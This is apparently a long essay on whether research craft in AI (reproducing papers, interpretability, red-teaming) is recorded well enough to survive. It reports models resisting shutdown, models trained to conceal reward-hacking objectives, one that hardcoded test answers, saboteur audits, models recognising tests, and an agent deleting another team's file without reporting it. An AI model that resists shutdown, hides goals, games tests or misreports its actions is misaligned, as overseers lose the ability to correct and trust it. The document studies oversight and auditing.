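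One of the 20 papers is about alignment, and examines how a common training method changes a model's internal workings so that the model produces less toxic text. GPT-5.5 scored 45.7% on it, well above its average, and the best version of the agent team scored 40.6%. These scores give no sign that alignment papers are unusually hard to rebuild, though one paper is very little evidence.

Newer tests count complete reproductions as well as partial credit. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, gave four agents 100 papers from a 2025 conference, with one result to reproduce from each. They grouped the papers by what the original authors had released:

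- With code, data and the trained model all available, the best agent reproduced 41% of the results.
- With code and data but no trained model, it reproduced 27%.
- With no code, the best agent reproduced 15%.

Releasing code seems to help a great deal, although some of the difference may come from the groups containing different papers. The 41% is more surprising, because Salunkhe and colleagues had checked that everything the agent needed was available, and it still failed on most of the papers. Knowledge missing from the record therefore cannot explain much of the failure. Failed attempts used on average only 29% of the computing time allowed, and the most common mistake was writing the whole method without checking any part against the paper's numbers. The agents were also weaker than the best models available at the time.

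A stronger model had a similar problem in other sciences. UniPat AI's *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) contains 93 tasks from fields such as optics, chemistry and robotics, all run in specialist software. GPT-6 Astra earned 59% of the marks on average but fully reproduced only 14% of the tasks. Agents often built and ran a plausible simulation, then failed to show that its results supported the paper's claim.

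A specialist had completed each of those tasks before any agent tried it. If these specialists were mostly outsiders to the original work, then the knowledge the agents lacked was common in the specialty, not confined to one laboratory. Such knowledge survives when a single group breaks up, because hundreds of other people have it. It would be lost only if the whole specialty shut down, the case MacKenzie and Spinardi had in mind.

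Other results support the same conclusion. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that no agent reproduced a physics paper from start to finish on one test, and that agents matched the published results on a minority of tasks from *Nature* and its sister journals. It also warns that an older model's score is weak evidence of how a newer model will perform.

Practice seems to help AI models replicate research. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Hughes, 2026) describes a fairly small model trained by attempting replications, which an automated judge graded. On papers not seen in training, it did better than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, two much more general models. Filling the gaps in a paper is therefore partly a skill that a model can learn by trying, even if nobody has written down how to do it.

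### Using failed reproductions to find what is missing

If AI systems become good at rebuilding methods from documents, a field would lose less when its people leave, and its archive of papers would be more useful than journal articles were to the physicists who tried to build lasers from them. The 2026 scores suggest that this is only partly true so far, and that methods published with code are much less likely to be lost than methods published without it. A working example may preserve a method even better. Xuan (2026), in *REE*, found that two leading agents given a working starter solution beat established expert solutions on more than 80% of 100 research problems.

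An agent may also succeed because it saw the original code during training. The paper will then look more complete than it is, which is a serious problem for anyone using the agent to judge completeness. This hardly matters for preservation, provided that somebody keeps the model and can still run it.

Agents' failures could help people find knowledge that nobody has recorded. None of these studies was designed for this, so the method here is an inference. A research group could give an agent one of its papers, then the paper with the code, and then both with the authors' answers to the agent's questions. If the agent fails until the authors answer, their answers contain something that the record lacked, and the group can add it. If the agent still fails with everything available, as the agents in *RECLAIM* usually did, it may not be good enough. Trying several different agents, or asking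 a new colleague to do the same task, could help show whether the problem is the agent's ability or missing information.

The authors cannot answer questions about steps they do not know they take, so an agent might follow every instruction and still get a different result. In biology, the two sides could argue for years about whose procedure was at fault. In machine learning, the original group can often rerun its code. If the old result comes back, someone can find the difference by swapping parts of the two programs until the result changes. If it does not come back, the original finding may have been wrong.

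This exercise need not cost much. Chen and colleagues spent about $33 a paper to run GPT-5.5 and about $42 to grade each attempt. Writing a PaperBench rubric took weeks, but a group that only wants to find gaps could skip the rubric and check whether the main result was reproduced. It would have to do this while the authors were still available to answer questions. The exercise would miss any skill the authors used before they had a method to write up, such as deciding which experiment was worth running.

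## Interpretability: how much of the craft is recorded

Interpretability researchers start work on a project well before they have a method to write up. They can read every number inside a language model and rerun the model as often as they like, which nobody can do with a brain. But Neel Nanda, head of the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in July 2025 that people do not know what the numbers mean. "Mechanistic" means that researchers try to explain how a model arrives at an answer as well as what it answers.

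### One project, step by step

The small language model GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Some heads detect that John appears twice, some suppress the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name to the end. Researchers call such a group of components a circuit. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) calls this circuit a landmark.

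The first step is to choose a behaviour to explain, and papers seldom record the alternatives. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, complain that researchers often report selected examples where a method works and omit the failures. Readers therefore cannot tell how many other behaviours the method failed to explain. According to *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), most of the successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. Nanda (2025), in *How I Think About My Research Process*, advises beginners to take a problem from a mentor or extend a published paper, because choosing well often requires research taste.

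Next, researchers need a hypothesis about the mechanism. To form one, they might look at attention patterns, which show which earlier words an attention head draws on, or use the logit lens, which shows what word the model would predict if its computation stopped partway. Nanda writes that researchers often start this stage without knowing the right question, and that beginners get stuck because they think they should already have a hypothesis. He recommends running many quick experiments, plotting the results in different ways and keeping a document of the interesting ones. A beginner can follow this advice and still not know which odd results are interesting.

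Choosing a method comes third. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to recognise a concept, such as a harmful request, from a model's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks this activity down into a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope each feature matches a recognisable concept. Circuit-tracing tools search for the components that affect an answer and map the connections between them.

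Practitioners can learn how to run all of these from papers and code, but they learn from experience when such methods are unnecessary. For example, Palisade Research had reported that some models resisted being shut down partway through a set of maths problems. Nanda told Wiblin that his colleague Sen Rajamanoharan read the models' written reasoning and suspected that they were confused about which instruction mattered more. When he changed the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown was more important than finishing, the resistance disappeared. Nanda's team then ended the project without using any of its more elaborate methods.

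The fourth step is to intervene on the model's internals, often by activation patching. In Nanda's example, researchers ask a model which sport Michael Jordan plays, then ask the same about Babe Ruth. They rerun the Ruth question but replace one component's activity with its activity from the Jordan question. If the answer moves from baseball towards basketball, that component carries relevant information. A common measure of the effect is

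recovery = (patched score − Ruth score) / (Jordan score − Ruth score)

In an invented example, suppose the score measures how much more weight the model gives to "basketball" than to "baseball", and is −4 for Ruth, 6 for Jordan and 1 after the patch. The patch recovers 5 of the 10 points between Ruth and Jordan, so the component accounts for half of the difference. Barez and colleagues warn that this fraction can exceed 1 or fall below 0, and that it is unreliable when the two original scores are close.

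This is probably the best-recorded step. The open-source library TransformerLens has functions for it, so researchers don't need to write their own. But they still have to choose the second question themselves. A researcher who compared Jordan with another basketball player would see no change, even after patching the component that supplies the fact.

Finally, researchers try to refute their own explanation. Nanda writes that this requires "constant active effort", including looking for other explanations, comparing the method with simple alternatives and checking for bugs. He told Wiblin about a well-known paper from David Bau's group, which altered a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then directed people who wanted to visit the tower to Rome, so the researchers seemed to have edited a stored fact. Later work suggested that they had added a stronger association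 that overrode the old fact. If a prompt mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model could answer Rome. Anyone can run this test now that it has been described, but a newcomer checking a different explanation would have to think of a different test.

### What the documents offer a newcomer

A newcomer to interpretability has much more to work from than Collins's laser builders had. ARENA is a free course, and Nanda keeps an annotated reading list. Barez and colleagues released code notebooks that reproduce important findings. Neuronpedia, a public website, lets people look up features that others have found and labelled.

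Newcomers can also download sparse autoencoders that others have trained. This is black-boxing, since people can use an autoencoder without knowing how to make one. But each autoencoder describes a particular model, so someone studying a new model would need to train another. To make its set for Google's Gemma 2 models, Nanda's team used 20 petabytes of storage and about as much computing as GPT-3 took to train, according to the summary of Wiblin's interview. Training is also a craft, because many interpretability methods have numerous settings and, as Barez and colleagues note, give results that vary with seemingly irrelevant factors.

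Nanda thinks interpretability has better teaching materials than newer areas of AI safety. Even so, he advises people to start with tiny two-week projects they can abandon, rather than read twenty papers first, because they learn the work by doing it. He also mentors in MATS, a programme where people with no background in the field produce conference papers within a few months. Their progress is an encouraging sign of how quickly talented people can learn, but they have a mentor, so it doesn't show what they could do with the documents alone. Nanda found his latest group notably more productive than earlier ones and guessed that language models were the reason, partly because they are good at explaining things to newcomers to a field.

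So a competent programmer with no contacts could probably reproduce known results and patch a small model. It is less certain that they could find something new and know it was right.

### Searching for a planted objective

Auditing games test that second ability. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then asked four teams who did not know the objective to investigate. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training without doing what the trainers wanted. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). According to the summary of Wiblin's interview, the winning teams succeeded because they used sparse autoencoders.

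The result shows that skilled people can sometimes find a concealed objective, but four teams are too few to estimate how often. Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 19% to 99%. Collecting more data is also hard. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) points out that auditors differ in skill, that expert auditors are scarce, and that nobody can play the same game again after learning the answer.

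Anthropic therefore gave the game to an AI agent with chat, interpretability tools and a way to search the training data. The agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first ideas, so the researchers ran many copies and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Four independent attempts at 13% would include at least one success about 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴). If "many" means more than four, either the copies tended to miss the same things or the agent combining their findings often failed to recognise a correct answer. The researchers had developed the agent on this game, so it might do worse on a new one.

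For a larger test, Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B by training in each of 14 hidden behaviours in four ways. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per attempt. With ordinary chat alone, it found the behaviour 35.5% of the time. With its best tool, it found the behaviour 58.0% of the time. That tool had a helper model write many pieces of text for the target model to continue, and used nothing from inside the target. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall.

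This seems to conflict with the first game, in which interpretability tools were important to the agent's success. The way the researchers planted the behaviour may explain part of the difference. Marks and colleagues had trained their model on documents describing the behaviour. When Sheshadri and colleagues did the same and used the weaker of two methods to train the model against confessing, tools for examining the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Those tools helped little or made results worse on models that had learned from example conversations or had stronger training against confessing. So the first game may have been an unusually favourable case for interpretability.

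The agent often had useful evidence but failed to use it well. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that just returned the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder gave a good clue by picking out features about the format of programming-competition problems, but the agent followed up with general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. The tool was fully documented, but interpreting its output took a skill that the documentation did not supply, at least to this agent. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve.

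In a 2026 game described on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, a single human auditor working with an automated agent had to say which of five models were saboteurs. The auditor used a lighter version of the company's pre-release audit. If audits generally go this way, fewer people will practise a whole investigation, even as the company runs more of them.

### AI agents as newcomers

Agents can also try the separate steps of a project. They are like a newcomer who has read everything and has nobody to ask, although they may also have read the answers.

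Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 explain the components of six circuits that people had already analysed. Its explanations agreed fairly well with the published ones. But Claude could also recite the published analysis of the Mary-and-John circuit, including the positions of individual heads, without running any experiments. The agent had not mentioned recognising this circuit while working on it. To check whether the agent used the experimental evidence at all, they mixed in scrambled results. Its accuracy dropped sharply once more than about 70% of the results were scrambled, so it was not relying on memory alone.

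Khan and colleagues avoided the problem by using 84 small circuits that other researchers had built from known programs, so the correct explanation of each was on record, but not in any famous paper. Their agent had to observe each component, propose what it did, and test the proposal by intervening. The best models identified the general role of 79% of the components and the overall task of 83% of the circuits.

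The models had most of their trouble with testing. In a sample that people checked by hand, the three stronger models' hypotheses almost always followed from what they had observed, scoring 1.94 out of 2. Their plans for testing those hypotheses scored between 1.24 and 1.71. GPT-5.4 wrote the best plans, but only 52% of its code ran without an error. Many of the errors were mundane, such as miscounting positions because of an invisible marker at the start of the text. A colleague could point that out in a minute, and a better manual could include it.

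Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general-purpose agent, without prescribing the steps. It intervened on the model in 15 cases, relied on observation in 12, and in the other 4 worked out the task from the examples without loading the model. It still identified the task as often as the more disciplined agent did, so grading the agents on that answer alone would not have shown that Claude Code often skipped the experiment.

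*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a more realistic search. An agent had to search a dictionary of 131,072 Gemma 2 features for the one that best matched a concept, such as Portuguese text. It wrote its own test sentences and could see how strongly each feature responded to them.

| Measure | Best agent | Features chosen by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to the concept and not to similar text | 92.9 | 98.9 |
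| Pushes the model's output towards the concept when amplified | 31.5 | 57.8 |
| Overall score | 65.8 | 85.6 |

Agents were good at designing comparisons but often misread the results. Claude Opus 5 rejected a candidate for a feature about cats after noticing that it also responded to "copycat killer" and "catalytic converter". But when looking for a Portuguese feature, it wrote matching sentences in three languages and then submitted a feature that responded more strongly to English (4.50) than to Portuguese (3.81). The gap in the table suggests that finding a feature that responds to a concept is much easier than finding one that controls the output. It does not measure how much an expert's experience would help, because no human did the task under the same conditions.

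Other researchers are writing down more of the procedure. *Mechanist* (2026) describes a team of agents that proposes hypotheses, runs experiments from a library of 32 methods, and checks the results. Its full instructions are public, so they also serve as a written record for people. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that examines a study's code and data as well as the paper. The agent agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time and found 51 problems that human reviewers had missed. At least part of the skill of refuting an explanation can therefore be written down, especially checks that reviewers know how to do but rarely have time for.

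### When nobody agrees what a good explanation is

All these scores depend on somebody knowing the right answer, and Haklay and colleagues found reason to doubt the published answer for at least two of the six circuits. In one, earlier researchers had labelled a head a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the word or word fragment just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues then checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. In another circuit, which tracks what each box contains, several heads did not consistently behave as the original paper described. An agent that described a head more accurately than the published label might therefore have scored lower than one that repeated the label.

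Interventions don't always settle such questions. A common test is to switch off a component and see whether the behaviour disappears. But Khan and colleagues also studied a circuit for adding three numbers in which some heads have backups. Switching off one of these heads may change nothing, even if the model normally uses it. Researchers who disagree about an explanation can then also disagree about whether the test was fair, much as in the experimenters' regress.

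Barez and colleagues write that the field lacks standard ways to evaluate explanations and tends to reward persuasive ones over faithful ones. They propose checking five things: whether the method identifies the right components, how much of the behaviour those components account for, whether the result is stable, whether the components cause the behaviour, and whether the explanation helps people predict what the model will do. They admit that running all five checks takes a lot of resources and that the pass marks would be somewhat arbitrary.

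The arguments over sparse autoencoders show why this matters for certifying skill. By mid-2024, researchers could use them on models with billions of parameters, and the field was putting more effort into them than into any other method. A year later, Nanda told Wiblin that they were useful but overhyped. They sometimes produce odd features, such as "starts with E but isn't the word elephant", and his team found that simple probes were better at detecting a concept researchers already had in mind. Training a second autoencoder from a different random starting point can produce different features. Someone who has spent two years learning to read these features has a real skill, but other experts may doubt how much the features reveal about the model.

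Nanda also said that the most ambitious aim, understanding a model completely enough to be sure it was not deceiving people, was probably dead. He now favours methods that help with a specific task, even if they rest on partial understanding. Barez and colleagues call this approach pragmatic and contrast it with ambitious work, whose supporters argue that real safety requires complete understanding. The survey rates the ambitious approach as harder for a deceptive model to fool but also harder to apply to large models, and does not say which approach is better overall.

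The practical turn should make some of the craft easier to recover. In one test, probes detected harmful requests with 99.9% accuracy, including requests that had got past the model's usual refusals. A newcomer who builds a bad probe can see the low score and try again. This works less well for detecting deception, because researchers have reliable labels only for models in which they planted the deception themselves. Anthropic and Sheshadri et al. both warn that planted behaviours may not resemble those that arise on their own.

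### Whether today's methods are worth preserving

A sceptic could argue that little of this craft is worth preserving because it will soon be out of date. The recent history of interpretability gives this argument some force. Nanda said that some people were still studying how models perform small algorithmic tasks, a topic that was popular three years earlier but that he thought was no longer very productive. A team that stopped work in mid-2024 with perfect notes on training sparse autoencoders would have preserved a technique that he called overrated a year later.

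Old methods do come back, though. Researchers popularised probes between about 2015 and 2018, and in 2025 Nanda's team preferred them to newer tools for some jobs. Sparse autoencoders grew out of work on sparse coding from the 1990s. But these ideas survived in published papers, so their return supports preserving the literature more than it supports keeping research teams together.

The case for preserving the craft is stronger for the last step, refuting explanations, because researchers have to do it whichever method they use. Much of that habit exists in other experimental sciences and would survive there. Interpretability researchers add knowledge of how researchers can misread these particular models, as with the backup heads and the drowned-out fact about the Eiffel Tower. Some of that knowledge might stop applying if developers changed the basic design of their models. Wiblin raised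 a version of this worry with Nanda, saying that interpretability always studies the previous generation while the newest models are the ones to fear. Nanda replied that AI could speed up interpretability research as well, and that such research needs relatively little computing power.

The sceptic is probably right about most tricks for particular tools, and losing them would do little harm. A record of explanations that looked convincing but turned out to be wrong would stay useful for longer, and papers tend to omit them. Writing this record would take little effort while the people who made the mistakes are still around.

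### The four questions at each step

| Step | Has anybody recorded the skill? | Can an outsider use the record alone? | Who holds it? | Does it fade without practice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a behaviour | The choices, but seldom the rejected alternatives | Partly, by extending a published paper | Individuals, often mentors | It probably goes out of date faster than people forget it |
| Form a hypothesis | The standard first experiments, but not how to spot a promising oddity | Often for small circuits, less often in an open-ended audit | Mostly individuals | Unknown |
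| Pick a method | Yes, in courses, code and shared dictionaries | Largely, though opinions about which method is best change within a year or two | The wider field | Advice goes out of date quickly |
| Intervene | Yes, more fully than any other step | Yes, with many coding errors at first | Mostly software | People get rusty, but the software lasts if somebody maintains it |
| Try to refute the explanation | General advice and some automated checks, but few failed explanations | Least of all, judging by how often agents skip or misread tests | Partly the group, because colleagues catch errors that authors miss | Unknown, and people may not notice the loss |

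The last column is mostly conjecture, because none of these studies followed researchers who had stopped practising. There is also little evidence that refutation is partly a group skill, but Nanda's experience supports the idea. One of his papers needed two follow-ups to correct its errors, and he told Wiblin that he thinks he believes the third paper but is not entirely sure. If the field had shut down after the first paper, its archive would have contained the errors with no sign of a problem.

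## Red-teaming: how much intuition has been turned into tools

Red-teamers try to catch a model doing something it should not, such as misleading a user or ignoring its developer's rules. This is a simpler aim than that of interpretability researchers, who try to explain how a model works. The term comes from war games, in which a red team plays the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that there is no consensus on what red-teaming of AI should cover or how to assess it.

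### The work and the intuition behind it

A red-teamer chooses a kind of failure to look for, sets up a situation where it might happen, reads the model's response and decides what to try next. When the model fails, the red-teamer checks whether the failure happens again, judges how serious it is and tells the developer.

Red-teamers' intuition consists largely of hunches about what to test and decisions about how much the results matter. Suppose a bank is testing an assistant that answers customers' questions, and in one conversation it describes an account accurately but leaves out a fee. A beginner might attribute this to chance, but someone with more experience might suspect that the assistant avoids unwelcome news and test whether it also plays down the risk of an investment. If it does so in one conversation out of fifty, somebody still has to decide whether the bank should delay the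 launch.

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) lists red-teaming exercises that used specialist red-teamers, experts in other subjects, paid online workers or members of the public. The exercises ranged from fewer than 100 participants to more than 1,000. Evidence about professionals may therefore apply only weakly to people who took part briefly.

### What practitioners could put into words

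For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. They started with the people most active in online discussions and asked each for more names, as Collins had done with laser builders. They also asked interviewees to share their screens and talk through a live attempt, hoping to see tacit knowledge that ordinary questions would miss. The sample included research scientists, an artist and an inventory worker at a cannabis farm.

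The interviewees had no agreed name for the activity. Six called it "prompt engineering", four called it "red teaming", and at least 18 other names came up, including alchemy and spellcasting. One said he relied on "snap judgments about what techniques will work". Another objected to calling his methods a toolbox, because people know what a tool does. He compared them to a pile of potions and said he had "no idea what's in them".

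Yet Inie and colleagues listed 12 strategies and 35 techniques from these conversations, which averaged under an hour each. They report that later researchers, often working from other evidence, arrived at largely overlapping categories. Much of the craft was therefore what Collins would call relational knowledge, which could be written down but hadn't been. The list is less helpful for deciding which technique to try when, which is what the snap judgements were about.

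Most interviewees had no organised record of what they had tried. One kept track "internally in my brain" and in a jumble of notes, and many thought they should keep better records. This fits the economists' argument that people often don't write down what they know because doing so takes effort.

Inie and colleagues concluded that red-teaming loses elements of its craft if people reduce it to an automated process. Two of them had also worked on an automated testing tool, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate this loss. But one interviewee helped analyse the interviews, and people who enjoy a hobby may like to call it magic. Talk of magic and potions may also reflect how little anyone understood the models, rather than the speakers' skill.

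Practitioners in a later study had more trouble deciding what counts as a failure. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of test questions. Two were unsure whether a model that supplied a song's lyrics had breached copyright. One had deleted 100 copyright questions from a well-known collection because he disagreed with how its makers labelled them. Another pointed out that a model may answer a dangerous question with fictional instructions that would help nobody, and people disagree about whether that is a failure.

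These judgements depend on law, language and custom, so they resemble Collins's collective tacit knowledge. But all 22 interviewees had a background in computer science, 15 were doctoral students, and none had done red-teaming with experts from outside computing. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* likewise reports that most red-teamers employed by companies have limited proficiency in subjects such as law, history and ethics. The field may never have had some of the knowledge that red-teaming needs, in which case a hiatus could not destroy it.

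Interviews also favour knowledge that people can put into words. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues acknowledged that watching people work could have revealed more tacit knowledge, but they wanted to know the reasons for people's choices, and much of the work is confidential. The practitioners were also new to red-teaming. In *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li 2025), which draws on 17 interviews in China, more than half of the participants had under a year's experience and nobody had more than four years. A weapons designer with that little experience would still have been a trainee, and researchers can't yet know what a red-teamer learns in twenty years.

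### People against automated testers

If intuition matters, people should find problems that programs miss. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compared manual and automated attempts at the same challenges. Automated attempts succeeded more often on most challenges, particularly those that required systematic search or pattern matching. People sometimes did better on those that required creative reasoning or a new approach.

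That result makes sense, but solving a set challenge is only part of red-teaming, because whoever wrote the challenge has already decided what to look for and what counts as finding it. Skilled people may also have been more likely to automate their attempts, which would make automation look more effective than it is.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) gives another reason why it is difficult to compare programs with human testers. The testers range from experts to people with almost no experience, so their average can mislead. Suppose that in a group of 100 people, ten experts each succeed half the time and the other 90 never do. The average success rate is 5%, so a program that succeeds 20% of the time does four times as well as the average but less than half as well as each expert.

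Programs and people also differ in how much each attempt costs. A program that succeeds 100 times in 10,000 attempts has a success rate of 1%, while a person who succeeds 5 times in 50 has a rate of 10%. Which one did better depends on whether the developer cares about the number of problems found, the time taken or the money spent.

Automated testers can also start from human ideas. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) describes a program that succeeded 75% of the time using only techniques that people had devised and 78% using only techniques it had proposed. With both, it succeeded 82% or 86% of the time (the paper gives both figures), so adding the human techniques raised its success rate by 4 or 8 percentage points. These figures come from the tool's developers, and the model that proposed the new techniques had probably learned from published human work. The success rates also don't indicate which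 of the problems mattered.

Nobody has a complete list of a model's faults, so these comparisons cannot show how many faults people and programs both missed. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) points out that the field has no standard measure of success. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) favours using programs for coverage and people for strategy, because manual testing is slow, expensive and inconsistent.

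That division of labour could make it harder to train new red-teamers. *Effective Automation* argues that badly designed automation may limit people's chances to build expertise. If programs run all the routine tests, newcomers will have to start with the hardest judgements, without the practice those tests used to provide. In an Anthropic experiment, junior programmers learned less when they had an AI assistant. That makes the concern plausible, but nobody has run such an experiment with red-teamers.

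### What Petri does and what it leaves to people

Testing a model by hand can involve inventing a company, writing its emails, running the model, reading what it did and adding up the results. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that does most of this. A researcher describes a scenario in ordinary language. One AI model, the auditor, then plays the users and simulates any software the tested model tries to use, and another model scores the conversation for behaviour such as deception or flattery. Anthropic says testing an idea takes only minutes of hands-on work.

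This is black-boxing, as when biologists buy a machine to copy DNA. However, people still have to think of the idea, write the scenario and revise it after seeing the results. Anthropic found the tool most valuable when researchers read the transcripts carefully as well as tracking the scores.

One of its first studies shows why. Some models that discovered wrongdoing at a fictional company tried to report it to outsiders. The researchers then replaced the wrongdoing with explicitly harmless acts, such as putting sugar in sweets or clean water in the ocean, and models sometimes reported those too. Anthropic suggests that the models were partly following a familiar story pattern. Petri could run the harmless version in minutes, but a person had to come up with the idea for it.

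Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes how its developers write scenarios. They brainstorm widely, draft and discard, try the drafts on a few models, and revise whatever the auditor misunderstood. This guidance is useful, and it comes with a library of 181 worked examples. But the developers spend most of their time brainstorming, and the instructions for that step are the vaguest. They include reading about real incidents and talking to colleagues.

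The update also addressed models' tendency to recognise a test and behave differently, which makes testing less reliable. The developers rewrote unconvincing scenarios by hand and added a program that rejects implausible messages from the auditor. On Anthropic's own models, the typical rate at which models mentioned being tested fell by 21.7% with the rewriting alone, 37.2% with the program alone, and 47.3% with both. The combined reduction is close to the figure of about 51% (1 − 0.783 × 0.628) expected if the two worked independently, so the manual work still helped when the program was also in use.

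These changes also made several models seem less likely to take drastic action without being asked. When the developers read the transcripts, they found that some models had overlooked the opportunity to act, because it now came later and among more mundane material. Anyone who looked only at the scores could have missed that the test had become weaker and concluded that the models were safer.

Researchers cannot read every transcript, though. Petri 2.0 produced 362 for each model, which would take about 60 hours to read at ten minutes each. Researchers depend on the scoring model to pick out the interesting ones, and they may never see a strange behaviour that it doesn't flag.

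Anthropic has a commercial interest in Petri's results, and its Claude Sonnet 4.5 narrowly came out best in the first comparison. Anthropic warned that this model's tendency to speculate about being tested complicated the ranking. It has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people will see the results as neutral. As a result, the tool also no longer depends on one company's interest in maintaining it. Petri still needs capable models to act as auditor and judge, and the companies that own those models can withdraw them.

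### A standing set of tests

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports how models perform on 17 sets of tests. One set measures how often agents cheat at ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a narrower ranking of four models' safeguards, which FAR.AI had begun in July.

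A table of percentages doesn't show the many decisions about what to count. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting this. Gray Swan defines cheating to include crossing a boundary the agent should respect, as well as tampering with the scoring. Another company might have called the deletion carelessness and so reported different percentages.

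The tracker also relies on people for new attacks, which Gray Swan collects through public competitions. The company has run 19 of them since September 2024 and paid more than $1 million in prizes. If the competitions stopped, it could keep running its existing tests for years, but they would increasingly check for failures that models no longer have.

Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train models on them. This protects the results, but it also prevents outsiders from learning from the questions or continuing to use them if the company closes. Some of the firms Gray Swan ranks are also its customers. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that it helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test models before release.

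### When the target keeps changing

MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument assumes that knowledge stays useful as long as people keep it. A bomb design that worked in 1960 would still work now. Red-teamers can't count on this, because developers keep changing the models and fixing the weaknesses people find. During their interviews, Inie and colleagues heard of methods that stopped working from one week to the next. A participant in Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' study called the risks "a moving target".

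Under the formula for forgetting in factories, newcomers catch up with veterans sooner when knowledge goes out of date faster. If half of what red-teamers know goes out of date each year, a veteran never has more than two years' worth of current knowledge. A newcomer who learns at the same speed has one and a half years' worth after two years, or 75% of the veteran's limit. If only 5% went out of date each year, the veteran's limit would be 20 years' worth, and the newcomer would have about 10% of it after two years.

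Rapid change makes red-teaming skill both more fragile and less worth keeping. If half of what a red team knows went out of date each year, a team that disbanded for two years would return with only a quarter of its knowledge still current, even if nobody had forgotten anything. But a new team could quickly make up most of the difference, so paying the old one to stay idle would not be worth the money. The 50% rate is invented, and no source here applies the uninvention thesis to red-teaming.

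Some evidence suggests that people can learn red-teaming quickly. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that an undergraduate could become "pretty competent without years and years of experience". The best performer in the company's original competitions was a lawyer from Melbourne. Fredrikson wants more people to join his contests, so he has reason to make the work sound accessible, but the events of late 2022 support his claim. Hardly anyone had practised on chatbots like ChatGPT, yet people published failures within hours of each big release.

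Reinvention would probably take longer now. One professional told Inie and colleagues that he could not remember a model his team had failed to make misbehave. In Gray Swan's competition of November 2026, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against the most resistant model, compared with 11.4% against the least resistant. If attempts were independent, a person who tried 100 times against the most resistant model would have a 74% chance of never succeeding. Without a teacher, that person would struggle to tell whether the model was resistant or the attempts were poor, as the Glasgow physicists did with their sapphire.

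The work has also become more technical. Fredrikson said testing agents takes much more expertise than fooling a chatbot, so fewer people are able and willing to do it. The competitions' online community has stayed at about 15,000 members, but he thinks it would have shrunk if the company had not worked to keep people engaged. A craft can therefore lose practitioners while demand for it grows.

Inie and colleagues observed that specific red-teaming techniques usually go out of date sooner than the broader strategies behind them. Knowing how to write a fair test or recognise a misleading score should last longer still. But as models improve, people may get less practice at noticing failures. One interviewee worried that if false statements became rare enough, people would forget what they look like and stop checking. By the same reasoning, a red-teamer who has read a thousand harmless transcripts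 may be less alert when reading the next one.

### The four questions

The record of red-teaming includes lists of strategies, test questions, Petri's scenarios and millions of logged conversations, but practitioners have seldom written down why they tried one thing before another. Developers use what red-teamers publish to fix their models, so published techniques soon stop working. Developers can still use them to check that a new model has not brought back an old fault. Techniques that a company keeps private may be lost if the company closes.

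An outsider with general training can run Petri from its documentation and could probably find known kinds of failure within days. Ren and colleagues cite research in which templates helped people without expertise do better. It is much less clear that an outsider could think of an unlisted kind of failure or judge whether it mattered.

Individuals can be very good without a team, as the Melbourne lawyer was, but Inie and colleagues made team effort part of their definition of red-teaming because people constantly borrowed and adapted one another's ideas. Professional red teams built up their methods from the same public discussions. Inside a company, the group also has to agree on which findings should delay a release. Ren and colleagues cite evidence from related work on AI ethics that reorganising teams disrupts institutional memory. If a company rehired its best tester after such a reorganisation,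 it would regain that person's hunches but might not regain the group's agreement about when to delay a release.

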